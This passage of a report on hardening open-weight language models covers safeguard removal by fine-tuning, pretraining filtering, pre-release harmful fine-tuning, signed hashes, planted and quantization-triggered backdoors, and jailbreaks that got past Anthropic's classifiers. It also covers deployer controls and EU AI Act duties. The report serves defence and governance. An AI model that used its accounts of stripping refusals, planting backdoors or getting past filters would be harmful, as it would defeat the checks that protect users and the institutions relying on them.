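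Some defences look stronger because their evaluations exclude such attacks. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, add a component that blocks learning from harmful examples, and report that attack success stays close to its level before fine-tuning. But they assume that the developer can protect this component, for example by encryption, and exclude attackers who delete or bypass it. That assumption might be reasonable for a licensed copy in a customer's data centre. If the developer publishes all the weights in the ordinary way, an attacker can remove the component.

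### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals exposes only information the model learned in training, so a developer can limit what is exposed by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models from scratch on data from which a multi-stage filter had removed text related to biological threats, then tried to teach the models the missing material.

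The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text (roughly 2,000 books). The best tamper-resistant training has withstood only a few hundred steps in outside tests. The comparison is imperfect because restoring refused answers and teaching a new subject are different tasks. But an attacker gains much less from a model if they have to supply that much text to teach it the subject than if they only have to remove its refusals.

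Casper and colleagues report that the filter used less than 1% as much computation as training did, but also discarded many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that the filter missed something until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous material they were given to read. A filtered model connected to a search engine might find the material itself, so a deployer who adds search could undo part of the developer's work.

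A filter also can't remove a skill that ordinary users need. For example, writing an exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding and fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering and doesn't give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

How well filtering training data works depends on how the developer does it. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one implementation of filtering ineffective for that model. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering could also leave a model too "naive" to notice that someone is misusing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that filtering can prevent misuse more robustly, but still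 describes the safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall.

### Training the worst version before release

If a developer can't prevent others from removing a model's safeguards, it can assume they will be removed and measure the consequences. On isolated machines, it fine-tunes its own model for harmful tasks, tests what the result can do, and only then decides whether to publish the original.

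In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and, with web browsing, at biology tasks related to creating threats. They compared these harmful versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with other companies' open-weight models. The harmful versions did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, they were at most slightly ahead of the open-weight models that anyone could already download. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

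Trying to remove a model's refusals and testing what it can then do is more useful than counting refusals, because it measures what an attacker would have after removing them. But the developer's best attempt is only a lower bound on what others could achieve, since the developer can't recall the weights after release and outsiders can keep trying for years with better methods and data.

Comparing a model with those already available can also let risk build up slowly. If each of five releases raises the success rate on dangerous tasks by three percentage points, each increase looks small, but together they add 15 points. A developer needs a fixed limit as well, which is roughly what the comparison with o3 provided.

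Other developers have been less specific about their tests. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company assesses its open models' capabilities and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk it can't sufficiently reduce. It is unclear from these statements whether either company first trains the model to cause harm. Without that step, a test could miss what a copy with its safeguards removed would do.

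Outsiders can run part of the test once a model is public. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic also reported that, in a separate test, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, so it has an interest in the result.

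## Handing over the model: documents, added defences and legal duties

Once a developer releases a model, the deployer has to build the rest of the protection. The hypothetical bank can only do that well if it knows which attacks the hardening covers and if the model file on its servers is the one the developer tested.

### What a hardening claim has to contain

Suppose the software company's brochure promises that its model "has undergone extensive adversarial training and resists jailbreaks and prompt injection". That may be true, but the bank can't act on it. Nobody at the bank can tell whether the testers used the same file, whether they tried hiding instructions in a payment reference, or how long they kept trying. A usable claim for the same model might look like this:

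| Part of the claim | Sample text |
|---|---|
| File tested | The 16-bit weights, tokenizer and prompt template whose hashes appear in the signed list |
| Attacker assumed | An outsider who has a copy of the weights, can write 140 characters in a payment reference, sees no replies from the bank and wants to change a customer's address |
| Tests and effort | 300 cases with mock account tools. An automated search made up to 800 queries per case, and two people who knew the training method spent 120 hours on the cases it failed to break |
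| Results | Attacks changed the address in 30 cases (10%), nine of them within ten queries. The model correctly handled 880 of 1,000 ordinary requests |
| Not tested | Scanned letters, web pages, languages other than English, hostile customers using the chat |
| Changes that void the results | Fine-tuning, quantization, a different prompt template, any new tool or source of text |

With 300 cases, the true rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be from 7% to 14%. The list of things nobody tested may be more useful to the bank than the 10% figure, because it shows where the bank has to run its own tests or avoid using the assistant.

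The bank plans to fine-tune and compress the model, so the results will stop applying almost at once. It can still use the claim as a baseline for its own retests if the developer also supplies the test cases, mock tools and judge. However, a deployer that trains on the test cases can no longer learn much from testing with them, and an attacker who obtains them learns which attacks nearly work. A developer can share them with a bank under contract, but publishing them alongside open weights also gives them to attackers.

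*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, advises deployers to require a threat model from the developer. That would give the bank the description of the attacker, but not the results. A bank that pays for a licence can require the rest in its contract, but someone who downloads a free model has nobody to require any of it from.

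### Checking the file

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint has 256 bits however large the file is, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The check works like this:

1. The developer calculates a hash for every file it tested. This includes the prompt template, because some defences against prompt injection depend on it.
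2. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key.
3. The bank verifies the signature with the developer's public key. It should get this key by a separate route, since anyone who swapped the files on a download page could also swap a key published there.
4. The bank recalculates the hashes from the files it received and compares them with the list.

If everything matches, the bank has the files that the developer signed. The match is not evidence that the developer tested them well or that nobody tampered with them before they were signed. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) shares with its foreign partners, makes the same point about changes made before publication.

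Such changes can be hard to find. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then leaked a project's credentials whenever a trigger appeared. If the person who planted the backdoor also signs the file, the signature will be valid. Testing the file as received may also miss a backdoor. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built translation models that never confused friend with foe in tests at full precision but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantization.

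The bank's own versions need records too, because each round of fine-tuning or compression creates a file with a new hash that the developer never signed. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) points out that companies rarely keep such records. Cisco's toolkit compares two models' design, tokenizers and weights to determine whether they share an origin. The bank could use it to check a reseller's claim that a product derives from a hardened model, but would still have to test whether the hardening survived.

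### What filters achieved at Anthropic

A filter is a separate classifier that reads what goes into a model or comes out of it and can stop the exchange. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented examples. They block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained them:

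1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language for what the model may and may not discuss.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers that cover each rule.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples, and puts some into the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, adding harmless examples to limit false alarms. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can cut an answer off halfway.

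In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested the filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts and found that the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The model needed 23.7% more computing. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, but in a sample of 5,000 conversations that rise could be due to chance.

People were more successful than the prompts at getting past the filters. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. Over the next two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that real attackers would lack the automatic grader that gave participants feedback, and that the company left the filters unchanged all week but could have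 updated them in normal service.

In an earlier trial, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answer, but the surrounding software then let through up to 128 more tokens. A deployer therefore has to test the installed system as well as the classifier.

### The successor and its breaks

The first version judged inputs and outputs separately, so attackers could split a request into innocent-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Then they reduced its cost. In the final design, a probe reads the guarded model's own activations and calculates a weighted sum of them at each token. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system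 combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team paid testers to attack each design. A vulnerability is "high-risk" if an attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing, relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
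|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers now add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. False refusals also fell by less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. It sets 0.05% against the 0.38% from 2025, an 87% drop, but the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when the newer paper compared the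 two.

The bounty testers found no attack that got the third design to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. UK AISI, the British government institute, also broke Constitutional Classifiers with the automated search described earlier, and its attack worked on questions not used in the search.

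The bounty testers found no universal jailbreak against the newest design. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic was still claiming in June 2026 that nobody had found one against Claude Mythos, and it described the jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially "narrow". The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks makes sense for weapons, where an amateur would need reliable help with many steps. It is less reassuring for a bank, because an attacker who wants to change one address needs only one narrow jailbreak.

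Jailbreaks that get past filters often make the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Losses that large would hamper someone trying to follow a chemical procedure. But lost capability is another safeguard that helps a bank less, because an assistant needs very little skill to change an address.

### Which parts a deployer can copy

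A bank can copy most of the method, though not the finished product. It could write its own rules, such as never acting on instructions found in a transaction list, have an ordinary language model produce thousands of examples, and fine-tune a small open-weight model on them as an exchange classifier. Its 50,000 old chats would help it set the threshold, since a filter with a false refusal rate of 0.05% should stop only about 25 of them.

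The probe suits a bank that holds the weights, because the bank can read the model's activations, which a customer of OpenAI's service, such as Emirates NBD, generally can't do. The probe also needs far less computing than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. But fine-tuning changes the activations, so the bank would have to retest the probe, and probably retrain it, after each round.

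The testing is harder to copy, because few banks could arrange 1,700 hours of expert attacks on a filter. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its one-week public trial alone. A bank also cannot assume that a ready-made filter has had equivalent testing, since the four that Nasr and colleagues attacked let most adapted attacks through.

The bank could afford the false refusals if its filter were as accurate as Anthropic's. At a rate of 0.05%, the hypothetical service that handles a million requests a day would refuse about 500 harmless ones, at a cost of $50. A filter against prompt injection may be less accurate because, like the model, it needs information about where each piece of text came from.

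### Permissions, approval, logs and updates

Narrow permissions limit the damage when both the model and the filter fail. The bank's account software, not the model, should check who is logged in and refuse to open any other account. The assistant then can't read another customer's transactions, whatever an attacker persuades it to try. Once the model has read text from outside, the bank can also switch off any tools that make changes, though this would make the assistant less useful to a customer who asks about a payment and then wants to send one.

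Human approval suits the few actions that could do real harm. The bank's software should write the approval message from the action itself ("Change address to 14 Mill Lane?"), because a hijacked model could describe the change misleadingly. The customer usually has to give the approval. If employees did it instead, and 2% of a million daily requests took them 30 seconds each, the bank would need about 167 hours of staff time a day. But customers may stop reading the messages if they see too many, so the bank shouldn't ask them to approve harmless actions such as looking up a balance.

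Logging rarely stops the first attack, but it can limit later ones. The 2024 guidance advises deployers to record inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs. An attack prepared on a downloaded copy of the model may show no such repetition. After a customer complains, the bank can still search its logs for the same payment reference in other accounts, freeze recent changes and add the attack to its tests. The logs will contain customers' private data, so the bank has to protect them.

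The bank also needs a way to receive updates and undo them. The NSA recommends keeping hashes and encrypted copies of every release, running a full evaluation before switching to a new version, and preparing to return quickly to the last good version. Going back restores the old version's weaknesses, so the bank may have to tighten its filters or turn off some tools at the same time. Someone at the bank has to receive the developer's warnings. For a downloaded model, that means watching the project page, because the developer doesn't know who has a copy.

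### How far the official guidance goes

The 2024 guidance is for organisations that run other people's models on their own premises or in a private cloud, as the bank does. It also advises them to inspect imported models in an isolated environment, test them again after any modification and hire outside experts to attack the finished system. These steps are sensible, but the guidance leaves deployers to decide which results are "within acceptable limits" and mentions prompt injection only in passing. In April 2026, the NSA, Australia's cyber security centre and others published separate guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NSA, 2026).

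The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised its supply-chain guidance in March with the NSA and six other foreign agencies. The agencies want buyers to obtain an "AI bill of materials", which lists a model's training data sources and known limitations, and to keep a registry of the versions they have tested and approved. They also want contracts to set out each party's responsibilities and require suppliers to report vulnerabilities.

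Some of the advice conflicts with the evidence on hardening. NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, which can disrupt hidden malware, but they warn that this often lowers performance. These changes can also weaken the model's resistance to attack, so a bank that makes them should do so before its final security tests. The agencies also recommend adversarial training and say it can improve a model's overall performance, but in the image and chat experiments described earlier, it usually lowered performance.

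In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models. They advise deployers to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. They expect new attacks to appear faster than new weights, so they recommend controls that a deployer can update quickly, such as filters, rate limits and human oversight.

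Microsoft and NVIDIA both benefit when businesses adopt open-weight models. Microsoft hosts a July 2026 letter that calls openness potentially one of the most important paths to AI safety. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, publishes its own Nemotron models and expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. These interests are a reason for caution about the paper's claim that openness alone doesn't determine a system's risk, although the claim is reasonable. The companies' warning that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's safeguards without hurting its performance is easier to trust, because it could put buyers off and it agrees with independent experiments.

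In December, NVIDIA followed the paper with Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and training tools developed with Microsoft and other partners. Shared tests would help deployers compare developers' claims, but developers can train their models to pass them.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. The Act covers providers outside the EU if they sell there (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A system's provider need not be the model's developer. For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on a downloaded model would be the provider of that system.

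Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lives, and to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. The Article sets no maximum attack success rate, so regulators and the bodies that write technical standards will have to decide what counts as appropriate.

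These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, according to National Law Review. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for some existing systems. In general, a high-risk system already on the market before its date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Replacing an old model with a hardened one could count as such a change, so some companies have a reason to delay it.

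Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by running and documenting adversarial tests, and must reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

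Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on the system
- modifies it substantially, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The hypothetical bank's customer-service assistant is probably not high-risk. If the bank used it to decide who gets a loan, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to meet Article 15 itself. The original provider would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

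Becoming the provider of the underlying model takes much more. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Suppose the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens and the bank's 50,000 chats contain 1,000 tokens each. One pass through the chats would take about 1/200,000 of the original computing. But the threshold is a poor guide to how much hardening a deployer has undone, because, as described earlier, fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can greatly weaken a model's resistance to attack.

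### Where responsibility stays unclear

Many ordinary deployments fall outside both Articles. A small model in a customer-service assistant will usually be below the systemic-risk threshold, and the assistant isn't high-risk, so neither Article obliges anyone to test it against attackers. The Act also exempts most open-source models from the duty to give documentation to the companies that build on them, unless the models pose systemic risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers have no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly, and that their safety practices differ widely.

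For high-risk systems, it is unclear when a routine change counts as a substantial modification. Under the Act, this depends on whether the provider planned for the change in its original assessment and whether the change affects compliance or the system's purpose. Compressing a model to 4 bits might seriously affect its robustness or not affect it at all, so the deployer may not know whether it has become a provider until it has tested the compressed model.

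Contracts can settle some of this, for example by making the software company responsible for the model as delivered and the bank responsible for its own changes. But a single attack often exploits weaknesses introduced by both. After an incident, neither side could tell from the logs alone whether the cause was the original model, the bank's changes to the weights or the opening through payment references.

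If the bank has kept every version of the model, it can replay the attack several times on each, using the same prompt and mock tools. If the attack works about equally well on all of them, the weakness was there at handover. The company could still reply that its claim never covered payment references. Whether that excuses the company depends on what the two sides wrote down before the handover.
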